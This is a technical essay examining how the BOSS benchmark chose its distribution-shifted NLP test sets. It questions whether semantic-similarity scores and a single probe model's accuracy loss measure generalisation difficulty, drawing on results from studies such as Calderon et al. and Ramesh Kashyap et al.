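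A single distance score combines different kinds of change, even when it is carefully calculated. In *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, Chang and colleagues (2023) object to such all-purpose measures because tasks and models may be sensitive to different kinds of change. They measure differences in vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning separately, for individual examples as well as whole datasets. A suite's makers could use a similar breakdown to explain what kind of shift a test set represents. For instance, a tweet and a news report about the same football match are close in subject but far apart in structure.

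One way to check a distance measure before relying on it is to test it on collections whose degree of similarity is known. Ackerman, Kour and Farchi (2023) built such collections from two sets of paraphrases and tested whether various measures recovered the differences. They were concerned about measures that rely on very local comparisons. If every text in one collection has a close neighbour in the other, such a measure may give a small distance even when the collections as a whole are far apart. For a sentiment suite, a similar check would be to replace 10%, 20% and then 30% of a sample of reviews with tweets. A usable measure should rise at each step.

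### Why distance cannot reveal a changed labelling rule

Measures calculated from texts alone depend on p(x) and cannot detect a change in p(y | x), however good the encoder or formula is. For example, if someone copies a two-label test set and swaps all the labels, the texts are still identical, so the similarity score between the original and the copy is 100, the word overlap is complete, and MMD shows no difference between the distributions. But a model that was right on 90% of the original is right on only 10% of the copy.

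Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They assume that the labelling rule stays the same and point out that assessing a change in it requires labels from the new domain. *Predicting Temporal Performance Drop of Deployed Production Spoken Language Understanding Models*, a study of voice assistants, similarly notes that comparing unlabelled data can detect a performance loss only indirectly.

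Suite makers have labels, so they can test separately whether the labeling rule has changed. They could ask annotators to label a few hundred texts from the shifted test set using the training set's instructions, then compare these labels with the published ones. For BOSS's toxicity task, this would show how many tweets in Implicit Hate change category under the rules of Civil Comments. Frequent disagreement would mean that some of the model's apparent errors come from the change of rule. Annotation costs more than running an encoder, but a distance computed from the texts alone cannot replace it.

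### Whether distance predicts lost accuracy

If semantic distance makes a test harder for a model, datasets that are further from the training set should produce larger losses. Pokharel and Agrawal (2023), in *Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Samples*, tested this on 12 datasets, three for each of four tasks. They fine-tuned BERT on each dataset and tested it on all three datasets for the task. Within each task, they cut the datasets to the same size, which left only 635 training examples for inference. They then compared the models' scores with four measures:

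- Cosine similarity, which they averaged over pairs of texts.
- MAUVE, which groups embeddings into clusters and compares how two collections are distributed among them.
- Wasserstein distance, the least amount of movement needed to turn one distribution into the other.
- Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how far two probability distributions are from their average.

Pokharel and Agrawal favoured Wasserstein distance. One rank correlation between this distance and performance had the expected sign for 10 of the 12 training sets. But each correlation uses only three test sets, one of which is from the same dataset as the training set. A suite's makers already know that this one is closest, and need to know which of the other two test sets will be harder for a model. Pokharel and Agrawal's published figures are enough to count how often each measure predicts this correctly.

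| Measure | Embeddings | Right order for the two shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | Universal Sentence Encoder | 7 of 12 |
| Cosine | word2vec | 6 of 12, with one tie |
| Jensen-Shannon | word2vec | 5 of 12, with two ties |
| MAUVE | GPT-2 | 4 of 12 |

Guessing would get about six right. Wasserstein distance was wrong in all three question-answering cases, so most of its success came from recognising the training set's own test data. The comparison changes both the encoder and the measure, so it is unclear which one is responsible for the result.

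The design was too small to settle the question in any case, because Pokharel and Agrawal estimated similarity from only 20 texts per dataset. Yelp's training texts and SST-2's test texts had a MAUVE score of 0.94, where 1 means alike, but SST-2's training texts and Yelp's test texts scored 0.004. These scores should be nearly equal, since both compare Yelp with SST-2. SST-2's training texts also had a lower cosine similarity to SST-2's own test texts (0.66) than to IMDb (0.77). Averaging cosine over pairs can produce this result when a dataset is varied, because the average lacks the correction built into BOSS's score.

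Some of the accuracies are also suspect. A model trained on SST-2 scored 21% on IMDb and 16% on Yelp, and models trained on those two scored 17% and 19% on SST-2, although guessing between two balanced labels would give 50%. In GLUE-X, a BERT model of the same size trained on SST-2 averaged 89.36% on four sentiment datasets, including IMDb and Yelp. Pokharel and Agrawal's SST-2 labels were most likely reversed relative to the others, which would put the true scores between 79% and 84%. If so, this is an accidental example of a changed labelling rule, and none of their distance measures could have detected it. Correcting the scores would raise the count for Wasserstein distance to 8 of 12 and lower the count for each of the other measures by one.

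Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues ran a much larger test of 12 measures on 130 combinations of training and test domain. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, and correlated each measure with the loss of accuracy. The table shows some of their results, including those for Proxy A-distance, which is based on how well a trained classifier can tell two domains apart. The fewer mistakes the classifier makes, the greater the distance.

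| Measure | Part-of-speech tagging | Named entity recognition | Sentiment analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.018 | 0.223 | −0.012 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, word frequencies | 0.407 | 0.484 | 0.709 |
| Proxy A-distance | 0.477 | 0.426 | 0.538 |
| Wasserstein | 0.378 | 0.463 | 0.448 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.402 | 0.221 | 0.543 |
| Vocabulary overlap | −0.437 | −0.457 | −0.568 |

The correlations for vocabulary overlap are negative because more overlap means less distance. Simple word counts did about as well as modern embeddings, and better for sentiment analysis. Cosine was nearly useless in two of the three tasks, and Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues called it "an unreliable indicator of performance drop".

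This result counts against BOSS's score, but differences between the two studies weaken the comparison. Yuan and colleagues compared averages, whereas Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues calculated cosine from individual texts. They also used DistilBERT's embeddings, which lack SimCSE's contrastive training. Their sentiment domains were four types of product review plus movie reviews, a narrower range than BOSS's. The study doesn't show whether BOSS's score would predict losses better, but anyone using a cosine to select datasets should show that it predicts them.

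*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon et al., 2023) examines two kinds of performance drop across seven tasks. The source drop is a model's score on its own training distribution minus its score on the shifted test set. The target drop compares the model with one trained on the shifted set's own distribution, with both scored on the shifted test set. For fine-tuned models, the paper correlates each drop with the Jensen-Shannon divergence between word frequencies in the source and shifted data.

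| Task | Average drop (points) | Correlation with source drop | Correlation with target drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 3.45 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Natural language inference | 2.72 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Aspect-based sentiment analysis | 22.99 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Question answering | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Question generation | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Summarisation | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Title generation | 1.24 | 0.09 | 0.38 |

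Distance was a poor predictor of the source drop in five of the seven tasks. The difference in difficulty between the domains, which Calderon and colleagues measured by training and testing a model within each, was a better predictor. For fine-tuned models, its correlation with the source drop was at least 0.86 in those five tasks and about 0.5 in the other two. Distance was more closely related to the target drop, which makes sense because the target drop largely removes the effect of the test's difficulty.

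The weak correlations partly reflect mild shifts. The question-answering domains were different topics within SQuAD, and the average drop was less than a point, so there was little for any measure to predict. BOSS's shifts are larger, so distance might matter more there. But distance also predicted almost none of the variation in source drops across the inference domains, which were MNLI genres, even though their average drop of 2.72 points was not far below the 3.45 in sentiment analysis.

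Measures that involve a trained model can predict performance drops more accurately. *To Annotate or Not?* (Elsahar and Gallé, 2019) combined distances between domains with the model's confidence in its answers on the new texts and its reverse classification accuracy. Computing the latter involves training a second model on the first model's labels for the new texts, then testing it on the original labelled data. For sentiment analysis and sequence labelling, the paper predicted performance drops with an error as low as about 2%.

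*The Flaw of Averages* (2025) also favours measures based on a model's behaviour. It compares ways of grouping the questions within a benchmark, and grouping them by similarity between a model's predictions recovered the known subject areas best. Ordinary text embeddings were a close second at estimating how evenly a model performs across those areas. This suggests that embeddings capture something relevant to performance, although grouping questions within a benchmark is a different problem from choosing between datasets. In a suite, a measure based on a model's behaviour would make BOSS's two criteria harder to separate, since a candidate could count as distant because the model performs poorly on it.

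### GLUE-X's claim that larger shifts cause larger losses

Yang and colleagues state that performance on GLUE-X falls further as the distribution shift increases. They support this with plots of word overlap and MMD for each task, which readers have to compare with the accuracy results themselves. They give no correlation between distance and the drop in performance.

Performance losses on shifted data vary greatly between tasks. ELECTRA-large, the best model overall, lost 2.6 points on average when tested on the shifted sentiment sets instead of SST-2, 22.6 points on other paraphrase data instead of MRPC, and 36.5 points on the Grammar Test instead of CoLA. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor Grammar Test results to that set differing most from the training data. But CoLA's separate scoring scale or a different labelling rule could widen the gap without any change in semantic distance.

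A symmetric distance such as MMD also cannot predict performance changes that depend on which dataset is used for training, because its value is the same in both directions. In Pokharel and Agrawal's experiments with two multiple-choice datasets, a model trained on CommonsenseQA scored 35 points higher on QASC than on its own test set, while a model trained on QASC scored 44 points lower on CommonsenseQA.

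A fairer test would compare shifted sets within the same task, using the same training set and scoring scale. GLUE-X allows few such comparisons because most of its training sets have only one or two shifted sets. Its main results also average all the shifted sets for a task, so readers cannot see whether MNLI-mismatched, by design the nearest of MNLI's three shifted sets, caused a smaller loss than SNLI or SICK.

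## Measuring difficulty by a model's loss of accuracy

Distance scores poorly predicted how much accuracy a model would lose, so Yuan and colleagues also measured the loss directly. They trained one model for each task and tested it on every candidate test set, which takes little compute because each task needs only one training run. But a model can lose accuracy for reasons other than unfamiliar text. The new test may be harder for any model, its labels may occur in different proportions, or its texts may be too long to fit in the model's input.

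### BOSS's probe model

The probe model is the model a suite's makers use to measure difficulty. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned it on the training set, scored it on the held-out part of that set and on each candidate, and preferred candidates on which it lost a lot of accuracy. In natural language inference, for example, the probe scored 89.40% on MNLI, 87.32% on SNLI, 63.32% on WANLI and 36.19% on ANLI. By this measure SNLI is easy, with a loss of about 2 points from the MNLI score, and ANLI is very hard, with a loss of 53.

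The probe was a T5 model for every task except named entity recognition. T5 generates text, so each input needs a template, such as a review followed by "All in all, the sentiment was" and a blank. Named entity recognition had no standard template method, and T5 did badly at it, so Yuan and colleagues used DeBERTa, which can label each word directly. They measured accuracy in the three classification tasks and F1 in the other two. F1 combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it finds.

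The probe's size is unclear. Yuan and colleagues label their tables of probe results T5-large, but they describe the question-answering probe as T5-base, which has less than a third as many parameters. A later table labeled T5-base has the same scores. They also call DeBERTa "base" in the text and "large" in a caption.

The probe's size matters because a different probe can change how difficult a dataset appears. T5-3B, a larger version also fine-tuned on MNLI, beat the probe by only 1.24 points on MNLI but by 9.78 on ANLI. In named entity recognition, DeBERTa scored 31.88 points lower on the legal texts of E-NER than on Few-NERD, whereas T5-3B scored 9.83 points higher. T5-3B would have been a bad choice of probe for this task because it scored just 46.80 on Few-NERD, but the loss still depends on the model as well as the dataset.

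### Source drop and target drop

The source and target drops that *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* compares with distance can also separate a hard test from a failure to generalise. In the paper's notation, they come from three scores:

- SS, for a model that trains and is tested on the original distribution (the source).
- ST, for the same model on the shifted test set (the target).
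- TT, for a model that trains and is tested on the shifted set's own distribution.

The two drops are then:

source drop = SS − ST

target drop = TT − ST

If we subtract the second from the first, ST cancels:

source drop − target drop = SS − TT

The two drops therefore differ by the gap between the two in-domain scores. This gap does not include ST, so it does not depend on how well the first model transfers.

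Suppose a model scores 90 on a test set from its source domain and 60 on a shifted set, and a model trained on the shifted set's own data scores 65 there. The source drop is 30 points (90 − 60) and the target drop is 5 (65 − 60). Training on the shifted set's data would have recovered only 5 points, so most of the loss, the other 25 points, comes from a harder test. If the second model had scored 88, the target drop would have been 28, and nearly all of the loss would have come from training on the wrong data. BOSS's probe would give a loss of 30 in both cases.

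The source drop can also fail to show a loss when the shifted test is easier than the source test. If a model scores 80 on its source test and 85 on the shifted test, its source drop is −5. But if a model trained for the shifted test would score 95, the first model is still 10 points short. This might be true of IMDb and Yelp, which the Amazon-trained probe handled well.

The target drop can also be negative. Calderon and colleagues imagine a model that learns from elementary maths problems and then takes a graduate-level test with a few warm-up questions. It might do better than a model that trained only on graduate-level problems and never mastered the basics.

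The target drop can reflect differences in labelling and training set size as well as unfamiliar text. Random labelling errors in the shifted set hurt both models, so their effect largely cancels. A consistent difference in the labelling rule still affects the drop, because the model trained on the shifted data can learn the new rule. For instance, a model trained on SemEval would learn what its annotators meant by "neutral", and part of its advantage over an Amazon-trained model would come from that. The training sets should also be the same size. Otherwise, TT may be low only because the shifted dataset has few training examples.

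### How often a large drop means a harder test

Calderon and colleagues measured both drops in more than 14,000 domain shifts. Of their 21 models, they fine-tuned 12 and prompted nine, including GPT-4, with a few worked examples. Each of their seven tasks has five or six domains, and every domain serves as both source and target. Within a task, all domains have the same amount of training data and roughly the same mix of labels.

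The table gives their results for fine-tuned models. The worst drops are averages over the models. The last two columns give R², the share of the variation in each drop that the gap between in-domain scores accounts for.

| Task | Worst source drop | Worst target drop | Source drop explained by gap | Target drop explained by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 13.23 | 17.05 | 34% | 8% |
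| Natural language inference | 7.14 | 5.12 | 83% | 6% |
| Aspect-based sentiment analysis | 36.05 | 36.55 | 27% | 12% |
| Question answering | 6.76 | 4.52 | 75% | 14% |
| Question generation | 4.55 | 1.21 | 96% | 2% |
| Summarisation | 4.81 | 2.49 | 95% | 58% |
| Title generation | 6.94 | 4.88 | 92% | 60% |

In five of the seven tasks, the gap accounts for at least three quarters of the variation in the source drop. Calderon and colleagues conclude that a large source drop often means the new domain is simply harder.

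Some of this relationship is automatic, because the source drop equals the target drop plus the gap. But the target drop also contains the gap, with the opposite sign. If scores on new domains were unrelated to either in-domain score, the last two columns would be about equal. They differ because a model's score on a new domain depends on the difficulty of that domain. In natural language inference, ST had a rank correlation of 0.82 with TT and −0.28 with SS. In question generation, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.28.

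This also makes the source drop the less stable of the two measures. When every domain serves as source and target, SS and TT have the same variance, and

Var(source drop) − Var(target drop) = 2 × [Cov(ST, TT) − Cov(ST, SS)]

The source drop varies more than the target drop whenever scores on new domains follow the target's difficulty more closely than the source's. It varied more in all seven tasks. In question generation, its standard deviation was 2.29 points, compared with 0.46 for the target drop.

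The two kinds of sentiment analysis are exceptions. In the aspect-based kind, a model must find the features that a review mentions, such as a laptop's battery, and the opinion on each. RoBERTa-large averaged 73.31 within a domain and 49.42 across domains, and its worst target drop was 32.41, a loss that harder tests can't explain. The source and target drops were both positive in more than half of the shifts in most tasks, so fine-tuned models usually had some trouble generalising, even where the source drop exaggerated it.

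The difference is starker for prompted models. GPT-3.5's worst source drop in aspect-based sentiment analysis was 37.0 points, but its worst target drop was 2.4. Some domains were much harder for the model than others, and examples from the target domain hardly helped.

Over all shifts in a task, the average source drop equals the average target drop, because shifts to easier domains offset shifts to harder ones. Keeping only the shifts to harder domains makes the two averages differ. In an invented example by Calderon and colleagues, both drops average 2.5 points over six shifts among three domains, but over the three shifts to a harder domain, the source drop averages 15 points and the target drop 1.7. Choosing a suite's test sets for their large source drops has a similar effect.

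BOSS's shifts are larger and also involve a change of annotators, so these percentages may not carry over to it.

### Why BOSS's losses cannot be divided

Yuan and colleagues did not train a comparable model on each shifted set, so readers cannot tell how much of a probe's loss is target drop. The missing scores would not be difficult to obtain. Twelve of the 15 shifted sets come with training data, and researchers could split Implicit Hate and E-NER, which have more than 10,000 examples each. Only AdvCivil, with 823 texts, is too small to split. Researchers would have to cut the training sets to equal sizes, because WNUT has 3,395 training examples and Few-NERD has 131,768.

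In a similar experiment, Yuan and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo with examples from BOSS's training set and, separately, with examples from the shifted set's own training data. The table shows the drops in points, calculated from their results.

| Shifted set | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|
| DynaSent | 10.57 | 1.92 |
| SemEval | 22.49 | 1.53 |
| SST | 12.68 | −0.12 |
| ANLI | 18.65 | 0.25 |
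| WANLI | 18.65 | −0.01 |
| AdversarialQA | 32.04 | 3.51 |
| NewsQA | 32.45 | 6.26 |

A few examples in a prompt change a model much less than fine-tuning does, so the target drops would probably be larger for a fine-tuned model. The source drops are still informative, because GPT-3.5 Turbo did 22 points worse on SemEval's tweets than on Amazon reviews without being fine-tuned on the Amazon data. This suggests that the tweets are hard to label correctly whatever data a model has learned from, and that this difficulty causes some of the probe's 41-point loss on SemEval.

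The probe got about half the labels right on both DynaSent and SemEval, but the best score by any model in the paper was 79.10% on DynaSent and 68.88% on SemEval. The room for improvement over the probe was therefore larger on DynaSent, which can't be seen from the probe's scores alone.

### Missing labels and different label proportions

DSC, like IMDb, has no neutral reviews. Suppose a model is right on 95% of positive reviews, 95% of negative ones and 83% of neutral ones. With equal numbers of each, it scores 91% overall, but it would score 95% without the neutral reviews. If the probe's accuracy on Amazon was distributed like this, its apparent gain of nearly two points on IMDb was a loss of about two. Researchers can avoid this problem by recalculating the in-distribution score using only the labels in the candidate test set.

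The two-label inference candidates, BioNLI and DocNLI, have a similar advantage, because a model that confuses "neutral" with "contradiction" is still marked correct if the scorer counts both as "not entailed". The probe scored 77.63% on BioNLI and 75.67% on DocNLI, higher than on any three-label candidate except SNLI.

Label proportions can have a larger effect, as they probably do on AdvCivil. T0-3B scored 10.60% on Civil Comments and 80.92% on AdvCivil, while LLaMA-7B, given examples from Civil Comments, scored 89.70% and 20.17%. The two models' scores on each dataset add up to about 100%, as they would if T0-3B labelled nearly everything toxic and LLaMA-7B labelled nearly everything benign. If so, about 90% of the Civil Comments test texts are benign, compared with about 20% of those in AdvCivil.

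A model that correctly labels 90% of benign texts and 60% of toxic texts in both datasets would have an accuracy of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 60 = 87% on Civil Comments and 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60 = 66% on AdvCivil. It would lose 21 points only because AdvCivil has a larger share of toxic texts. The probe lost 29.68 points. The 60% is a guess, so this example doesn't establish how much of the probe's loss comes from the label mix, but measuring its accuracy on each label separately would.

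The label mix may also explain why Yuan and colleagues found, in BOSS, that models with higher scores on Civil Comments had lower scores on AdvCivil, the opposite of the usual pattern. They suggested that the models were relying more on superficial clues that the adversarial changes had removed. A simpler possibility is that a model that answers "benign" more often scores higher on Civil Comments and lower on AdvCivil.

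Calderon and colleagues tested the effect of label proportions. They had originally fixed the share of unanswerable questions in their question-answering data at 20% in every domain. When they let it vary between 5% and 40%, RoBERTa-large's average drop barely changed, but its worst source drop rose from 6.01 to 13.74 points and its worst target drop rose from 2.53 to 10.55.

### Long inputs and faulty labels

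The length of ContractNLI's contracts may have affected the probe as well as the similarity score. Many T5 training scripts cut inputs to 512 tokens, which would leave less than a third of an average contract. The clause needed to answer a question would often be missing, and a model that sensibly answered "neutral" would be marked wrong. The input limit in BOSS's code is worth checking before relying on the probe's score of 37.06%.

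That score is suspect for other reasons too. T0-3B and T5-3B both scored exactly 46.29% on ContractNLI with no examples to learn from. Most likely, each gave the same answer to every pair, and 46.29% of the pairs have that label. If so, a constant answer would beat the probe by nine points. LLaMA-7B did no better than guessing on MNLI without examples, at 32.81%, but had the highest score of any model on ContractNLI, at 68.18%. A test of inference seems unlikely to produce that ranking. Suite makers should report what a constant answer would score on each candidate, since a probe that scores lower may be failing for reasons unrelated to the task.

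Length is a less convincing explanation for SearchQA, the hardest of the question-answering candidates. Its passages average 643 words, against 124 in SQuAD, but TriviaQA's average 673, and the probe scored 73.15 on TriviaQA and 37.47 on SearchQA. Semantic distance does not explain this difference either, since the similarity score between the two datasets is 94.17.

A more plausible cause is the way SearchQA was built, by pairing quiz clues with text that a search engine retrieved automatically. Such text can contain the answer without any sentence that supports it, and quiz clues are worded differently from SQuAD questions. Most of the questions still seem answerable. Davinci3, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 family, scored 69.55 with examples from SQuAD, although it may have already known some of the answers.

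Wrong or ambiguous labels also lower scores. In a task with two labels, if a model is right with probability a and a fraction e of the test labels are wrong at random, its measured accuracy is a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. With a = 90% and e = 10%, it is 82%, an 8-point loss caused entirely by the labels. Standard datasets contain such errors too. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times and found 526 of 9,815 test examples that all 100 models got wrong. Some of these arguably had the wrong label. In one, the hypothesis attributed a statistic to a report that the premise never mentioned, but the official label was "entailment".

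Relabelling a sample can reveal a changed labelling rule. It can also be used to estimate the rate of labelling errors, if the annotators follow the dataset's own instructions. If they agree with the published labels only 80% of the time, a model's score of 75% is only a small failure.

### Variation between training runs

Fine-tuning involves chance, so fine-tuning the same probe twice can produce different losses of accuracy. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the final layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. But on the subject-object swaps in HANS, a template-based test set, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. These swaps test, for example, whether a model thinks "the doctor visited the lawyer" entails "the lawyer visited the doctor". Depending on which of these models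 they used as the probe, a suite's makers could have measured a loss of anywhere from about 18 to 84 points.

The differences seem to reflect what the models had learned. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among the 100 models that could not be told apart by their MNLI scores. One group made some use of sentence structure, and the other behaved almost as if word order did not matter.

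HANS is an extreme case, and even there, results were reasonably consistent in five of its six main categories. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, tested a wider range of datasets by training each model ten times. They adjusted each dataset's standard deviation across runs for the dataset's size, then divided it by that of MNLI's matched test data. For RoBERTa-large, the ratio was 0.88 on MNLI-mismatched and 1.71 on SICK, but 10.27 on HANS and 27.38 on a test of numerical reasoning. A model's best and worst runs on the numerical reasoning test could be 10 points apart.

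Zhou and colleagues traced most of the instability to examples that a model gets right or wrong together. Let cᵢ be 1 if a run answers example i correctly and 0 if not. For n examples, the variance of accuracy across runs is:

Var(accuracy) = (1/n²) × [Σ Var(cᵢ) + Σ Cov(cᵢ, cⱼ)]

The second sum covers all pairs of different examples. Suppose a test has 1,000 examples, and a run has a 50% chance of getting each one right. If the outcomes are independent, accuracy has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If the examples come in ten blocks of 100 that succeed or fail together, the standard deviation is about 16 points. Datasets made from templates contain many such blocks.

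Most of BOSS's shifted sets contain varied text, so they are probably closer to SICK than to HANS. ContractNLI may be an exception, because it applies the same hypotheses to every contract. A run that handles one hypothesis incorrectly could make the same mistake throughout the dataset.

The size of the probe also affects stability. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each for BERT-base and BERT-large on MRPC. The standard deviation of test-set error across runs was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. On unlimited data from the same distribution, the estimated standard deviations are 0.21 and 2.08. Much of the variation in BERT-base therefore came from the particular examples in the test set, while the BERT-large models differed in quality.

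Yuan and colleagues report one probe score per candidate and no range. They repeated some other experiments five times but removed outlying results by hand to make their plots clearer. Those outliers are worth keeping when choosing test sets, because they show how much a dataset's apparent difficulty depends on the run.

BOSS appears to show run-to-run variation on AdvCivil. The fine-tuned model scores 57.47% in two tables and 50.67% in a third that is supposed to repeat the same results, a difference of 56 of the 823 texts. The other toxicity scores also differ between the tables, but the scores for the other four tasks match.

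However, a copying mistake is more likely. The scores of 87.15, 57.47, 63.77 and 68.83 for the four toxicity datasets appear twice in one table, once for ordinary fine-tuning and once for EDA, a method that adds altered copies of the training texts. Two training methods are unlikely to match to two decimal places on four datasets. Yuan and colleagues also write that the model loses more than 20 points on ToxiGen, as it does on the other two shifted sets. The loss on ToxiGen is 18.32 points with the repeated scores and 22.89 with the other set of scores, so the other set may be correct.

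A suite's makers should train the probe several times and publish the average and range for every candidate test set. Repeating the runs does not remove the uncertainty from a small test set. With 823 examples and accuracy near 57%, the 95% margin of error is about ±3.4 points, even for a single fixed model.

### Measures that do not depend on one probe

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates difficulty from many test-takers at once. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)). Researchers fit θ and b to a table of which models answered which questions correctly. One badly trained model would have little influence on a dataset's estimated difficulty. However, researchers would need every model's answer to every question, not just totals like those in BOSS.

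Researchers can also measure a dataset's usable information. They train one model on the dataset's texts and labels, and a second on the labels with blank texts, then measure how much better the first predicts the labels. A low value means that models of that kind can learn little from the texts, perhaps because the labels are noisy or the inputs are cut short. Like TT, usable information describes how hard a dataset is for a model trained on it. Researchers would still need the target drop to measure how much accuracy a model loses by training on other data.

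## How BOSS applied both criteria, task by task

Yuan and colleagues scored every candidate for similarity and probe performance, then chose three shifted test sets for each task. They first excluded candidates that shared a text source with the training set, then those too similar to it. If more than three remained, they dropped those on which the probe lost the least accuracy. Neither their paper nor their code repository, *ood nlp*, gives a threshold for similarity or accuracy loss, so they decided case by case.

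The test sets in BOSS follow the probe scores much more closely than the similarity scores. In four of the five tasks, the chosen sets are the three on which the probe scored lowest. In toxicity detection, natural language inference and question answering, BOSS keeps the candidate most similar to the training set and drops the least similar one.

### Sentiment analysis

Yuan and colleagues used sentiment analysis to explain their method. The probe scored 90.94% on held-out Amazon reviews. This table and those for the other tasks list the candidates from most to least similar to the training set.

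| Candidate | Similarity to Amazon | Probe accuracy (%) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSC | 86.02 | 95.63 | Dropped: also Amazon reviews |
| DynaSent | 57.30 | 47.38 | Kept |
| Yelp | 49.22 | 89.25 | Dropped: small loss |
| IMDb | 36.67 | 92.69 | Dropped: no loss |
| SST | 33.70 | 75.16 | Kept |
| SemEval | 24.74 | 49.90 | Kept |

SemEval is the easiest choice to defend because its tweets are the furthest from Amazon reviews and the probe classified only half of them correctly. SST and IMDb are both movie reviews, and BOSS could include only one of them because it doesn't allow two shifted sets from the same source. They are about equally far from Amazon, but the probe's accuracy fell nearly 16 points on SST and not at all on IMDb, so BOSS used SST.

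The choice of DynaSent is harder to justify by distance. Yuan and colleagues described it as dissimilar to Amazon, although only DSC had a higher similarity score. Their description is reasonable if it means that DynaSent's score of 57.30 is low in absolute terms, since the candidates they rejected as too similar for toxicity detection and question answering all scored above 70. But Yelp scored 49.22, making it even less similar to Amazon, so distance cannot explain why they kept DynaSent and dropped Yelp.

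DynaSent and Yelp are also very close, with the highest similarity score of any pair in the task (88.99), because much of DynaSent's material comes from Yelp reviews. Yet the probe scored 42 points lower on DynaSent. DynaSent targets sentences that a model got wrong, and its labels come from people judging single sentences, whereas Yelp's come from the star ratings of whole reviews. Either difference could make DynaSent harder without moving its average embedding far from Yelp's.

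Yuan and colleagues listed DynaSent's text source as "adversarial", which describes how its makers collected the text. If Yuan and colleagues had recorded where the sentences came from, DynaSent and Yelp would have shared a source, and only one could have stayed. The team would presumably still have chosen DynaSent because it was harder, so the label made no difference here, though it did in toxicity detection and question answering.

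### Toxicity detection

The probe scored 87.15% on Civil Comments, the training set.

| Candidate | Similarity to Civil Comments | Probe accuracy (%) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCivil | 95.17 | 57.47 | Kept: similarity expected |
| AbuseAnalyzer | 79.60 | 74.41 | Dropped: too similar |
| OLID | 76.20 | 85.00 | Dropped: too similar |
| Implicit Hate | 69.05 | 63.77 | Kept |
| Hate Speech | 66.89 | 80.43 | Dropped: smallest loss of the last four |
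| ToxiGen | 62.09 | 68.83 | Kept |
| HSOL | 50.96 | 75.98 | Dropped: Twitter, like Implicit Hate |

Yuan and colleagues first dropped AbuseAnalyzer and OLID for their high similarity to Civil Comments. They kept AdvCivil, the most similar of the seven candidates, because they had made it by altering comments from that dataset and therefore expected the texts to be similar. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, which reuses the toxicity sets, overlooks this exception when it says that BOSS's makers selected the three sets for their low similarity to Civil Comments.

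HSOL and Implicit Hate are both collections of tweets, so Yuan and colleagues kept only one. They chose Implicit Hate because they expected its indirect hostility to be harder to detect. The probe then scored 12 points lower on it than on HSOL, which they cited as support for the choice. Of the four remaining candidates, they dropped Hate Speech, which contains posts from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront, because the probe still classified more than 80% of it correctly.

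The similarity scores suggest that this use of text sources was too crude. Yuan and colleagues wanted the datasets within a task to come from diverse distributions, but their rules ruled out pairing HSOL with Implicit Hate, which have the lowest score of the 28 pairs in the task (41.73). HSOL is a collection of tweets containing preset toxic words, while many of the tweets in Implicit Hate express hostility without such words. The rules allowed both Implicit Hate and ToxiGen to stay, although their score of 79.79 is the fourth highest. That is slightly above the 79.60 between AbuseAnalyzer and Civil Comments, which Yuan and colleagues considered too high.

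A text's source may still matter in ways that an embedding misses. Tweets, for example, have length limits and their own conventions, whatever their subject. But the team had already removed much of what sets tweets apart when it cleaned the toxicity data, which weakens the case for treating all tweets as one kind of text.

The same three toxicity datasets are the hardest whichever version of the results is correct. Yuan and colleagues published a second set of scores for the datasets they kept: 50.67% on AdvCivil, 62.29% on Implicit Hate and 65.74% on ToxiGen. All three are lower than the probe's score on any candidate they dropped.

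### Natural language inference

The probe scored 89.40% on MNLI. The similarity scores come from a different version of SimCSE, so they are not comparable with those for the other tasks.

| Candidate | Similarity to MNLI | Probe accuracy (%) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| WANLI | 85.23 | 63.32 | Kept: similarity expected |
| CB | 68.11 | 63.40 | Dropped: too similar |
| SNLI | 47.42 | 87.32 | Dropped: too similar |
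| DocNLI | 34.91 | 75.67 | Dropped: small loss |
| ANLI | 16.27 | 36.19 | Kept |
| ContractNLI | 3.62 | 37.06 | Kept |
| BioNLI | 2.28 | 77.63 | Dropped: small loss |

Yuan and colleagues found no candidate with the same text source as MNLI, so they started with similarity. They considered most of the scores low, except those for WANLI, CB and SNLI. They dropped CB and SNLI but kept WANLI. They reasoned that some similarity was reasonable because WANLI was based on MNLI.

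WANLI consists of examples that GPT-3 wrote and people revised and labelled. *Robustness in Large Language Models* describes it as concentrating on linguistic patterns in datasets like MNLI that are often difficult for models. Its texts therefore resemble MNLI's, but with a higher share of hard cases. This makes WANLI useful for finding a model's weaknesses but weak evidence of how the model performs on text from a new source.

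CB is at least as good a choice as WANLI by both criteria, apart from a difference of 0.08 points in the probe's accuracy, so the decision between them was closer than the table suggests. CB is less similar to MNLI, and its sentences come from more varied sources than WANLI's, including the *Wall Street Journal*, the British National Corpus and recorded telephone conversations.

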